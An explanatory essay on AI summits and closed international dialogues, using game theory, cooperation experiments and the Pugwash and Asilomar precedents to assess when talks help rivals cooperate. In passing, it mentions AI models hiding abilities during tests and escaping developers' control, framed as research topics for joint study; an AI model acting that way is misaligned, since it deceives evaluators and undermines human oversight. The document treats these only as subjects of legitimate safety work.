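# AI Summits and Closed Dialogues as Places for International Cooperation

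## The kinds of meeting and who attends them

International meetings on artificial intelligence (AI) bring together governments, companies, research institutes and scientists to discuss its risks and uses. Some are public summits with heads of state, and others are small, invitation-only gatherings whose participants agree not to reveal who said what. Since November 2023, governments have held a series of four summits, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. Scientists, charities and United Nations (UN) agencies also run their own events, often attended by some of the same people.

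Much of the discussion is about advanced AI, meaning general-purpose models that can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies that build the most capable of these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

### Why competitors meet

Frontier developers compete for customers, staff and computing power, and the governments of the United States and China both want their own country to lead. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that advises summit hosts, bases its case for meeting on this rivalry in its page *AI Safety Summits*. It argues that companies are in a race and that malicious groups could use the resulting systems for cyberattacks or to create biochemical weapons, so governments have to intervene and coordinate. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose ground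 to one that does not, and governments can fear the same for their countries. The institute wants more regulation, but a reader can accept its premise about the race and still doubt that conclusion.

No treaty governs when companies may train or release a powerful AI model. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and China took no part in negotiating it. Ordinary diplomacy has not produced such rules either. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI only in May 2024, and few standing channels connect the two countries' companies, laboratories and testing bodies.

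Besides addressing AI's dangers, summit hosts want investment and standing. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments around the Paris summit, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the investment boost from the New Delhi summit at $200 billion.

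### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track one means official talks between governments, such as the US-China meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Track two means unofficial talks between private individuals from different countries, who may have access to their governments but do not speak for them. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior Chinese and Western computer scientists have met since 2023.

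Track 1.5 lies in between, since the talks are unofficial but some officials take part. An example could be a workshop on testing AI models where researchers from Beijing and California do most of the talking, and a few Chinese and American civil servants sit in and speak only for themselves.

A closed dialogue is any invitation-only meeting whose discussions are not public, and talks on every track can take that form. Many unofficial ones follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who attended. An engineer who learns at such a meeting how another laboratory's safety test failed can fix the same fault in their own test, but may not tell colleagues whose laboratory it was.

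### Declarations, commitments and institutes

A summit usually ends with a declaration, a non-binding text that governments endorse. The New Delhi declaration refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles", as reproduced in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. Governments can also endorse a declaration after the summit. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), by India's public broadcaster News On AIR, reported 88 endorsing countries and international organisations the day after the summit closed. By 2 March there were 92, according to LatestLY's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with landmark global declarations* (2026).

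Companies make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that the law does not require. At Bletchley Park, for example, the companies present agreed to support independent testing of their next models, as the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records.

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models. Britain presented its own at Bletchley Park as the first in the world. The British and American institutes still test models but have new names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, as CSIS noted, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

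### Government summits

The host government chooses a summit's name and theme and sends the invitations. The series has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, so it continues only as long as some government volunteers to host the next summit. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the 2027 summit, and the United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

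| Date | Host | Official name | Approximate attendance | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | 150 representatives | Bletchley Declaration; plan for state-led model testing |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Republic of Korea, with the United Kingdom (Seoul and online) | AI Seoul Summit | No published headcount; about 30 countries | Company safety commitments; network of AI safety institutes |
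| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair (Paris) | AI Action Summit | Over 1,000 people from about 100 countries | Declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| 16–21 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | India AI Impact Summit 2026 | 600,000 visits in person; over 100 countries | New Delhi Declaration |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | Not yet held | Not yet held |

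The British and Indian attendance figures cover different groups. Britain's 150 were the representatives who took part in the sessions. CSIS gives a cap of 100 people, but the host's count is the better guide. India's figure of about 600,000 comes from a government page, Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), and most of those people attended a large exhibition. News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026) reports that the electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the closing press conference that the exhibition had more than 500,000 visitors. The number of countries represented is a fairer comparison. Bletchley Park had 28, including the host, and New Delhi had delegations from more than 100.

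CSIS counted more than 1,000 participants in total at the Paris summit. On the opening day, China Daily (2025) reported the organiser's figure of more than 1,000 from the private sector and civil society alone, plus government representatives from nearly 100 countries. The summit's declaration, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), gives the figure as participants from more than 100 countries.

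Attendance at the Seoul summit is the hardest to establish, partly because the plan in the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* was for leaders to meet by video on the first day and digital ministers to meet in person on the second. The participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has 20 governments, but the programme in the same pages gives 30 as the number of countries expected at the ministers' session. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the ministers' statement, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), so the list of 20 is probably incomplete. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists the network of institutes, the company commitments and an interim scientific report on the safety of advanced AI among the summit's main results.

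Sources also differ by a day on when the New Delhi summit ended. Digital India gives 21 February, but News On AIR reported that morning that it had finished the day before. The gaps between summits have grown, from under seven months between the first two to sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva.

Presidents, ministers, company executives, academics and campaigners come to these events. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists those represented at Bletchley Park: 27 governments besides Britain's, 7 multilateral organisations, 40 companies and other industry participants, and 46 universities, research bodies and civil-society groups. The list includes the Chinese government, Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. About 150 people attended, so most of these organisations can have sent only one person.

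A government can also endorse a summit's text without sending many people. China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports one participant's remark that Chinese participation was "almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year.

The public sees the speeches, the declaration and usually some account of who took part, but not the working sessions. The British chair's summary lists eight groups of topics that participants wanted to return to, including a rule that developers must prove a model safe before they deploy it. It does not name the person or government behind any of them, so a reader cannot tell whether whoever proposed the rule had the power to bring it about.

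Much of the work happens before a summit. For the Paris summit, a steering committee brought together some 30 countries and international institutions, and more than 800 people joined contact groups that met regularly from the summer of 2024, according to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Switzerland plans a similar series of preparatory events, called Road to Geneva. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, says governments, businesses, researchers and civil society can all take part in the consultations. The summit itself lasts two days, which leaves little time to draft anything from scratch.

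### Researchers' conferences

Scientific societies, foundations and universities convene researchers' conferences. Researchers usually get onto the programme by submitting a paper rather than by invitation. At NeurIPS, one of the largest annual conferences on machine learning, reviewers assess submissions without seeing the authors' names, so a doctoral student in Beijing and an employee of Google DeepMind are held to the same standard. The papers and most of the talks are public. Participants do not negotiate a common text. The conferences mainly produce published research, but they also let scientists from rival countries get to know each other's work, and sometimes each other, without diplomats being involved.

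Summit hosts sometimes attach a scientific conference to the official programme. In Paris, the International AI, Science and Society Conference ran on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, a group of engineering schools. It was followed by a weekend of cultural events for the general public, a day-long forum for all participants, and then the session of heads of state and government. The French foreign ministry also announced more than 100 side events for the closing day. People who came for different parts of the week could have quite different experiences. CSIS observed that industry and investors looked for business, while everyone else seemed to hold "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". Some of the side events dealt with the loss of human control over AI, which the leaders largely did not address.

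### Closed dialogues

Research institutes, universities and charities convene most of the unofficial closed dialogues. The convener draws up the guest list, finds the money and often writes the first draft of anything the group publishes. Guests tend to be senior scientists, former officials, policy researchers and company staff, and the group is small enough to fit around one table or a few. If serving officials also attend, the dialogue is called a track 1.5 meeting.

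Closed dialogues vary a great deal in how much they make public. The International Dialogues on AI Safety publish joint statements with the signatories' names but keep the discussion private. Other groups publish nothing, and their participants may write a private memo for a ministry or just keep in touch. This makes closed dialogues hard to judge. The people best placed to say what one achieved are its organisers and participants, who have reasons to believe it was worthwhile.

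### Large public conferences with exhibitions

AI for Good in Geneva is both a trade fair and a UN conference. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, runs it with dozens of other UN bodies, and the Swiss government co-convenes it. The first took place in 2017. The 2026 edition, from 7 to 10 July, drew more than 10,000 delegates, as 王 and 马 (2026) reported in *AI造福人类全球峰会聚焦实际应用* for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. It set a visitor record, according to Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026).

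One stage was for technology still in development and another for tools already used in medicine, farming, education and climate policy. Chinese companies showed household robots and a model that generates video, and China's weather service presented a warning system called Mazu. Almost everything happens in public, and the usual results are demonstrations, training schemes and business contacts. In a closing speech, the ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, said AI governance had moved from discussion to practical action. The exhibits support her claim for applications, but they are not agreements between states.

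Chinese ministries and the Shanghai city government have convened the World AI Conference in Shanghai every year since 2018. It combines an exhibition with forums for companies and academics, and foreign officials and scientists attend. The Chinese government also uses it for diplomacy. At the opening in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI.

Three AI meetings in Geneva are easy to confuse. AI for Good is separate from both the Geneva AI Summit of June 2027, which belongs to the government series, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting for governments and other participants. The Global Dialogue first took place there in July 2026, just before AI for Good, and brought together several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). No summit in the government series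 has so far drawn nearly as many countries.

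## When talking helps rivals cooperate

Competing AI developers and competing governments each want to be ahead, but none of them gains from a disaster. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that almost all dealings between people mix common and conflicting interests in this way. Game theorists had paid most attention to contests like chess, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Current economic work on conflict and cooperation builds almost entirely on Schelling and the mathematician Robert Aumann, according to the background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, which they shared.

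Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that a speaker can send without giving anything up, that bind nobody, and that the listener cannot check. Much of what people say at summits and closed dialogues fits that description. Whether such talk changes what rivals do depends largely on what each of them stands to gain.

### A worked example

Suppose two developers are each about to release a new model. Each can either be cautious and hold the model back until testing is complete, or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for a developer, counting profit, market position and the risk of an accident.

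| A developer's own payoff | The rival is cautious | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It is cautious | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

Neither developer knows what the other will do. If *p* is the probability that the rival is cautious, caution brings 4*p* on average and racing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Caution is the better choice if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* is above 2/3. A developer that puts the chance at 60% expects 2.4 from caution and 2.6 from racing, so it races. At 80%, it expects 3.2 from caution and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back.

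Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. Both developers prefer the outcome in which nobody races, and each would race only because it doubts that the other will hold back. A meeting that raises each side's confidence in the other's restraint from 60% to 80% would change what they do.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to release wins most of the customers, racing brings 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Caution is then the better choice only if *p* is greater than 2, which is impossible because *p* is a probability. Even a developer that is certain its rival will be cautious gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. In this prisoner's dilemma, both developers would still rather have 4 each than 2 each, but trusting each other more does not lead them to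 hold back.

The required confidence rises quickly between these cases, reaching 80% when the payoff from racing alone is 3.5 and 100% when it is 4. Nobody can measure these payoffs for real AI companies, and people who disagree about the value of AI meetings often disagree about which game the companies are playing.

### Aumann's objection

Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise to cooperate proves little even in a stag hunt. A developer that has secretly decided to race gets 3 if its rival is cautious and 2 if its rival races, so it has good reason to promise caution to persuade the rival to be cautious. An honest developer would make the same promise, so the rival learns nothing from it.

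*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) distinguishes two properties of a promise. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want it believed only when they intended to keep it. In the stag hunt, a promise of caution is self-committing, because if the rival believes it and holds back, the developer gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. The promise is not self-signalling, for the reason Aumann gave. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same promise has neither property.

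Farrell and Rabin saw the force of Aumann's objection but suspected that talk would still help a good deal in a stag hunt. Farrell had earlier pointed out that the order of events matters. If a developer says it will be cautious before deciding what to do, and expects its rival to believe it, then caution is its best choice. If it has already decided, Aumann's objection is much harder to answer.

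### What experiments have found

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested this with 252 participants in Barcelona, almost all of them students. They played ten rounds for real money, with a random, anonymous partner each round. In most sessions, one player in each pair first sent the other a written note saying which option they intended to choose. One version of the game required the same two-thirds confidence as the stag hunt above.

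| Game | Message | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, two-thirds confidence needed | None | 21% |
| Stag hunt, two-thirds confidence needed | Before the sender chose | 84% |
| Riskier stag hunt | None | 13% |
| Riskier stag hunt | Before the sender chose | 88% |
| Riskier stag hunt | After the sender chose | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Before the sender chose | 2% |

In the stag hunt, one short note was enough to make cooperation normal, which is hard to reconcile with Aumann's view. But the note worked much less well when the receiver knew the sender had already chosen. Results in that condition varied widely between groups, and on the most cautious statistical test they did not differ significantly from those with no messages. A promise from a company that has already settled its plans may deserve similar doubt. In the prisoner's dilemma, 79% of the notes promised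 cooperation, but only 10% of the choices were cooperative.

Other results favour Aumann. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports a stag hunt in which both players sent messages. Players promised cooperation in 81% of messages but cooperated only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. Even when both had promised to cooperate, they kept their word only half the time. That figure was 96% when the researchers changed the payoffs so that a defector earned the same whatever the other player did. Charness later used the original payoffs with messages from only one player and got 84% joint cooperation, but could not say for certain why the results differed.

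*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 effect sizes from experiments on social dilemmas, in which each person does better by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. Communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average participant who could talk was more cooperative than about 84% of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) found effects of 0.51 for rewards and 0.70 for punishments across 187 effect sizes. The two papers drew on different sets of experiments, so these results do not prove that talking raises cooperation more than rewards or punishments do.

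The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma, so Balliet's average seems to conflict with Charness's 10%. The kind of talk explains much of the difference. Agranov's review, *Communication in Games*, finds that free conversation has a large effect in social dilemmas, while bare statements of intent have little or no effect. In one public-goods experiment that Agranov describes, video worked as well as meeting in person, but audio alone worked significantly worse.

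Meeting face to face seems to help mainly because it shows people whom to trust. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) found that face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attribute about 74% of the increase to participants recognising which partners were cooperative and acting on it. Many people will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma as long as they expect the other player to. For them, a clear conscience is part of the payoff, so the game is really a stag hunt.

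It is less clear that companies and states keep promises the way students in experiments do. A student who breaks a promise saves a few dollars and feels bad about it, while a chief executive has shareholders and may not be the person who decides. Real rivals are also rarely equal. Agranov finds that talk has only a limited effect in a stag hunt when just one player gains from the better outcome, and a developer that is far ahead may see little benefit in a joint slowdown.

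### What a meeting can add to words

Repeated contact can make cooperation worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that after every round there is an even chance of another, so the rivals can expect two rounds on average. Two developers that stay cautious each receive 4 per round, for an expected total of 8. A developer that cheats receives 5 in the first round and 2 in each later round, because its rival stops cooperating, for an expected total of 7. Caution can hold as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three. But each side has to see what the other did, and there has to be a next round. A company that expects the first powerful enough system to decide the race permanently doesn't expect a later round in which its rival could retaliate.

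Businesses that fix prices also rely on talking to their rivals. Agranov reports that in experiments, competing sellers charge more when they can talk freely, and that in one study prices tended to fall in rounds when the sellers could not talk. Competition law therefore restricts such conversations, and it can make company lawyers nervous about talks on slowing down AI.

A public promise puts a company's reputation at stake. If breaking the promise would lose a developer enough customers or staff to reduce its payoff for racing alone from 5 to below 4, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt again.

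Costly signals can answer Aumann's objection, though not in every game. In the stag hunt, a developer that plans to race gains only 1 by fooling its rival (3 instead of 2). An honest developer gains 2 if its promise leads both developers to be cautious instead of racing. A gesture that lowers the sender's payoff by 1.5, such as delaying a product to let outsiders test it, is therefore worth making only for an honest developer. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cheat gains 3 by fooling its rival, so any gesture worth making for an honest developer is also worth making for a cheat. The signal then has to lower the cheat's payoff more than the honest developer's, as opening a laboratory to inspectors might.

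Shared facts can change what players think the payoffs are. If scientists from both sides become convinced that a hastily built model is likely to harm its own maker, racing alone looks less attractive to everyone. Shared facts can also make racing more attractive. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, warn conveners that discussing powerful AI may make participants more interested in building it, or spread technical knowledge of how to do so.

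Guest and colleagues also see value in publishing a summary after a closed meeting. Experts in two countries may all be worried about AI and still do nothing, because each group assumes that the other would not respond in kind. A joint summary makes the worry common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that the others do too. In an experiment that Charness describes, Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer changed the payoffs of a group game so that players could avoid a loss only by coordinating on a better outcome. Groups moved towards that outcome when the change was common knowledge, but not when each player learned of it privately.

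Finally, a meeting can begin work on ways for rivals to check on each other. Suppose a developer in the prisoner's dilemma considers racing secretly while its rival is cautious. It would get 5 if nobody noticed, but 2 if a check exposed it early enough for the rival to race as well. Caution is the better choice if the chance of such exposure is above one in three, so imperfect inspection can be enough if it is quick.

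### Reading a rival's intentions

*Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018), by the political scientist Marcus Holmes, makes the best-known case for meeting in person. Holmes argues that people in the same room pick up each other's expressions, tone and posture, and that their brains partly simulate what the other person is doing and feeling. This, he says, lets leaders judge sincerity better than they could from letters. A central example is Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who first met in Geneva in 1985.

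The theory relies on mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when we act and when we watch someone else act. The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok and others dispute that these cells explain how we understand other people. People also struggle to detect lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined many experiments in 2006 and found that people correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Neville Chamberlain came back from meeting Hitler in September 1938 wrongly believing that Hitler would keep his word.

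The findings of He and colleagues fit Holmes better, but their participants were judging how cooperative a partner was, and neither person had diplomatic training. Even a correct reading of one person may not predict what their organisation will do. A scientist, for example, can be sincere about safety but have no say over when their employer releases a model.

### Pugwash and the missile treaty

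Supporters of unofficial talks cite the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs more than any other precedent. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) explains that they came as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. The organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

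Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, says the Pugwash conferences were influential in achieving the partial test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted one of the AI scientists' dialogues modelled on Pugwash, so this account comes from a supporter of such meetings.

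The ABM Treaty of 1972 is the case with the most detailed evidence. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, later reduced to one. American scientists had come to see such defences as dangerous. They thought that a country facing them would build more missiles to get through, and that in a crisis whoever struck first would have an advantage, since its defences would face only a weakened reply. In terms of the game, they wanted the Soviet side to see that a defence system was worth less than it seemed.

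The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Soviet scientists took up this reasoning through Pugwash and carried it to their leaders. Rani went through the argument step by step in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*. American scientists already had the idea when they came to the conferences, which fits the political scientist Emanuel Adler's view that arms control began as the idea of a community of American experts and then spread abroad.

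There is strong evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds about missile defence. The head of their delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with Americans. Much of the persuasion happened outside the main conferences. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, stresses the role of a smaller US-Soviet study group, first proposed at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow and led on the American side by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty. Some Soviet citizens who had not attended Pugwash turned against missile defence after reading American arguments. But in 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy in person, and Rani thinks it likely that the meetings made the difference for those who took part.

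The evidence linking the scientists to the Kremlin is much weaker. Kubbig credits the two groups with a "radical change" in the Moscow leadership's position. Rani found very little evidence that scientists appealed directly to leaders, although several had the connections to do so and the secrecy of Soviet policymaking may have hidden any appeals. Soviet officials did use the scientists' reasoning with the Americans, but perhaps only because the Americans would understand it. The leaders could also have heard it through official channels. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, presented it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, and Kosygin rejected it. The Soviet position changed over the next five years, and the scientists are one of several possible causes. Rani thinks they gave leaders an additional reason for a policy that other considerations already favoured.

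Some accounts of Pugwash come from people with an interest in presenting it favorably. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) discusses the archives on this history, including a document in Moscow that Evangelista found particularly valuable. It is a 1972 report by the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, who was trying to justify continued government support. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, notes that people closely involved in negotiating the 1963 test ban and the ABM Treaty credited Pugwash directly, and that Gorbachev told its co-founder Joseph Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views. This testimony is some evidence of Pugwash's influence, but people also tend to give generous credit to meetings they remember fondly.

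Sceptics worried that governments could influence the scientists. A US Senate subcommittee investigated the conferences in 1961, and some later critics described the scientists as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. The Chinese government controlled its delegation closely and used it for state purposes. The US State Department at times restricted which American scientists could pursue contacts with Soviet colleagues.

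Kraft and colleagues conclude that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may have influenced policy directly. That seems about right. Pugwash also cost very little. Its American branch estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year, roughly $500,000 in 2019 money, so even a modest chance that Pugwash helped with one treaty would make it a good investment. This doesn't show that the typical dialogue is a good investment, because people study Pugwash for its apparent success.

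### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

The other favourite precedent is a meeting of biologists. In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, came from the United States and about a dozen other countries to meet at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safety precautions where the estimated risk was higher, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

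Asilomar's results are easier to trace than those of Pugwash. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) drew on the Asilomar recommendations for the guidelines it issued in June 1976, and laboratories had to follow these guidelines to keep their NIH grants. But the pause came before the meeting, and the NIH had already set up an advisory committee in October 1974 at the request of Berg's group, so the United States would probably have adopted some rules without Asilomar. The meeting most plausibly changed what the rules contained, how soon they came and how willing biologists were to accept them.

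The lack of a disaster after Asilomar does not prove that its precautions worked. Later research suggested that most of the experiments were safer than critics had feared, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, and the historian Susan Wright has criticised them for narrowing the discussion to laboratory accidents. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building up a secret weapons programme that would use the new genetic methods. Asilomar helped biologists deal with accidents, which they already wanted to avoid, but did nothing about the Soviet programme.

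### Where AI differs

Biologists who ignored the guidelines could lose their funding, but frontier AI developers raise their own money, and no single funder can cut them all off. The nuclear negotiators dealt with weapons that their governments owned, whereas an agreement on AI also has to bind companies.

AI agreements are also harder to verify than limits on missile defence. Missile-defence sites have large radars and launchers that satellites can photograph. Satellites can also find a data centre, but they can't show what model is training inside or whether anyone has tested it properly. The scientists whose statement Gardels reproduces want funding for methods that would let states check a developer's test results without exposing its secrets.

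Pugwash also had time to persuade people slowly. Fifteen years passed between its first conference and the ABM Treaty, and eight between the Soviet delegation head's change of mind and the signing. AI developers release new models every few months, so persuasion at that pace could produce a sensible agreement about systems no longer in use.

In 1957 the first Pugwash conference could by itself open a channel between Soviet and Western scientists, who had almost none. AI researchers in China and the West already read each other's papers and meet at conferences, so one more technical workshop may add little. A meeting for frank talk about security has more to offer, because such talk is scarcer. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants, like the Soviet scientists at Pugwash, to have closer government ties on average than Americans. That may give them a better route to decision-makers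 but less freedom in what they say.

### Three questions for judging a meeting

A meeting should be judged by what it produced, which should be something an outsider could point to, such as a text, a promise, a testing method or a working group that met again. Private understanding can matter too, as it did for the Soviet scientists in 1964, but then somebody has to show who changed their mind and about what.

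One test of a summit is whether participants change their conduct afterwards. If a developer promises there to let outside experts test its models before release, the relevant evidence is whether the testers got access, how long they had, and whether the company ever delayed or altered a model because of what they found, not whether it made another promise at the next summit.

A developer that starts testing after a meeting may have planned to do so already, or a new law may have required it. Plans dated before the meeting help show whether the meeting made a difference, and so does a comparison with similar companies that stayed away. That comparison is always imperfect, since companies that accept an invitation may be more cautious to begin with. Where the records stay closed, as many of the Soviet ones did, researchers may only be able to give a rough probability.

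## Who is invited and what rules the room follows

A convener makes many of the choices that shape a meeting before anyone arrives, including who pays, who comes and what they may repeat afterwards. The fullest advice on these choices for AI is in the report on safety dialogues by Guest and colleagues, published on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley Park summit opened. Its advice is meant for unofficial, mostly technical talks about catastrophic AI accidents, with participants from at least the United States and China.

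Little research on such talks existed, so they chose three past examples of people from countries with strained relations discussing a dangerous technology: Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference, and a series of workshops on AI ethics that has brought together people from Eastern and Western countries since 2019. They also read two handbooks by practitioners of track two talks and drew on their own experience of AI policy.

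This evidence applies only loosely to AI dialogues. Guest and colleagues count just 12 of the 139 participants at Asilomar as coming from institutions in countries outside the US alliances, and six of those 12 came from Switzerland. The handbooks deal mainly with violent conflicts, often between groups within one country. Guest and colleagues had limited experience of AI safety dialogues, and they tell organisers to depart from their advice where the reasons for it don't apply. Their advice is informed judgement that nobody has tested by running similar meetings under different rules.

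### Purpose, money and place

Guest and colleagues recommend a narrow subject, because a group that tries to cover every harm from AI can treat each one only superficially. They also want participants to investigate a question together instead of negotiating. Participants might study how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability during a test. American and Chinese engineers can make progress on that without agreeing about Taiwan, and the habit of working together may help when they turn to policy. Paul Berg thought the technical puzzles at Asilomar, such as how to make organisms that could not live outside a laboratory, kept the scientists engaged in the rest of the conference. Ministers at a summit have less freedom to think aloud, and Guest and colleagues accept that talks between governments may inevitably involve more negotiation.

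The Pugwash conferences seem to have lost credibility in the United States because much of their early money came from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans considered too friendly to communism. Guest and colleagues advise conveners to seek funding from foundations with no strong ties to a political party or to a hard or soft line on any country taking part. Independence from AI companies matters too, but independent funders can be hard to find. For example, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has paid for meetings on AI risk, was also an early investor in DeepMind.

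The venue should be comfortable, easy to reach and on neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, which both have fairly good relations with Washington and Beijing. Visa rules matter as much as flight connections, since visa problems kept some scientists away from Pugwash. Guest and colleagues also recommend leaving time for shared meals and excursions, which is sensible because much of the persuasion over missile defence took place outside the main Pugwash sessions.

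### Choosing the guests

The track two handbooks recommend inviting people who want to solve the problem, will follow the meeting's rules and can think beyond their government's official position. Guests should also be well connected to the people the convener hopes to influence. These qualities do not always go together. A professor who advises a ministry can carry ideas back to it, but may feel less free to disagree with its position.

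Guest and colleagues suggest inviting people with both friendly and hostile views of the other countries, so that outsiders can't dismiss the group as one-sided. They also want participants to know how little power some of the others have, so that nobody feels deceived if an engineer argues for caution but their company rushes out a model the next month.

Including people from third countries can make a dialogue feel less like a contest between the United States and China. But of the ten countries that publish the most AI research, all except the United States, China and India are clear US allies. A convener who chooses third-country participants for their expertise will therefore tend to invite people from US allies, while choosing for political balance may mean accepting people who know less about the subject. Still, Guest and colleagues think a wider group is usually better, although agreement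 becomes harder to reach as more countries take part.

### Running the meeting

Guest and colleagues favour the Chatham House Rule for what people say. It makes participants more candid, and it can keep a good proposal from becoming controversial because of who first suggested it. They are less sure about hiding the guest list. Secrecy protects people whose careers could suffer if the public learned they had met a rival's scientists, but it also denies participants credit for attending. As a compromise, they suggest naming only those who would benefit and saying openly that the list is incomplete. They do not think a convener could or should hide the names from governments.

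Berg, by contrast, invited journalists to Asilomar. He later said their presence kept the conference from looking like a secretive group whose conclusions everyone else had to accept. The biologists needed more legitimacy than a group that only wants to understand the other side, because they wanted the public to accept their rules.

A facilitator can supply facts, point out when two guests are talking past each other, or describe what is happening in the discussion. Peter Jones, a track two practitioner whose handbook Guest and colleagues use, once ran talks at which each side thought its own politics were messy and the other side's orderly, so each expected the other to move first. Jones broke the deadlock by pointing this out. Moving a hard question to a small group can also help. Jones suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners, for instance, might get further with each other than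 their full delegations would.

Language causes trouble even when everyone speaks good English. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so a talk about AI *anquan* might concern a model that escapes its developer's control or hackers who steal it. Guest and colleagues recommend translators who know machine learning and suggest that experts write a shared glossary. American and Chinese nuclear specialists wrote one, and writing it seems to have helped them cooperate.

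If the dialogue is to continue, the convener also has to decide whom to invite back. Returning participants know the rules and have had time to build trust, while new ones bring other skills and widen the network. Guest and colleagues recommend no particular mix, but the reasoning about repeated games favours keeping a core of regulars.

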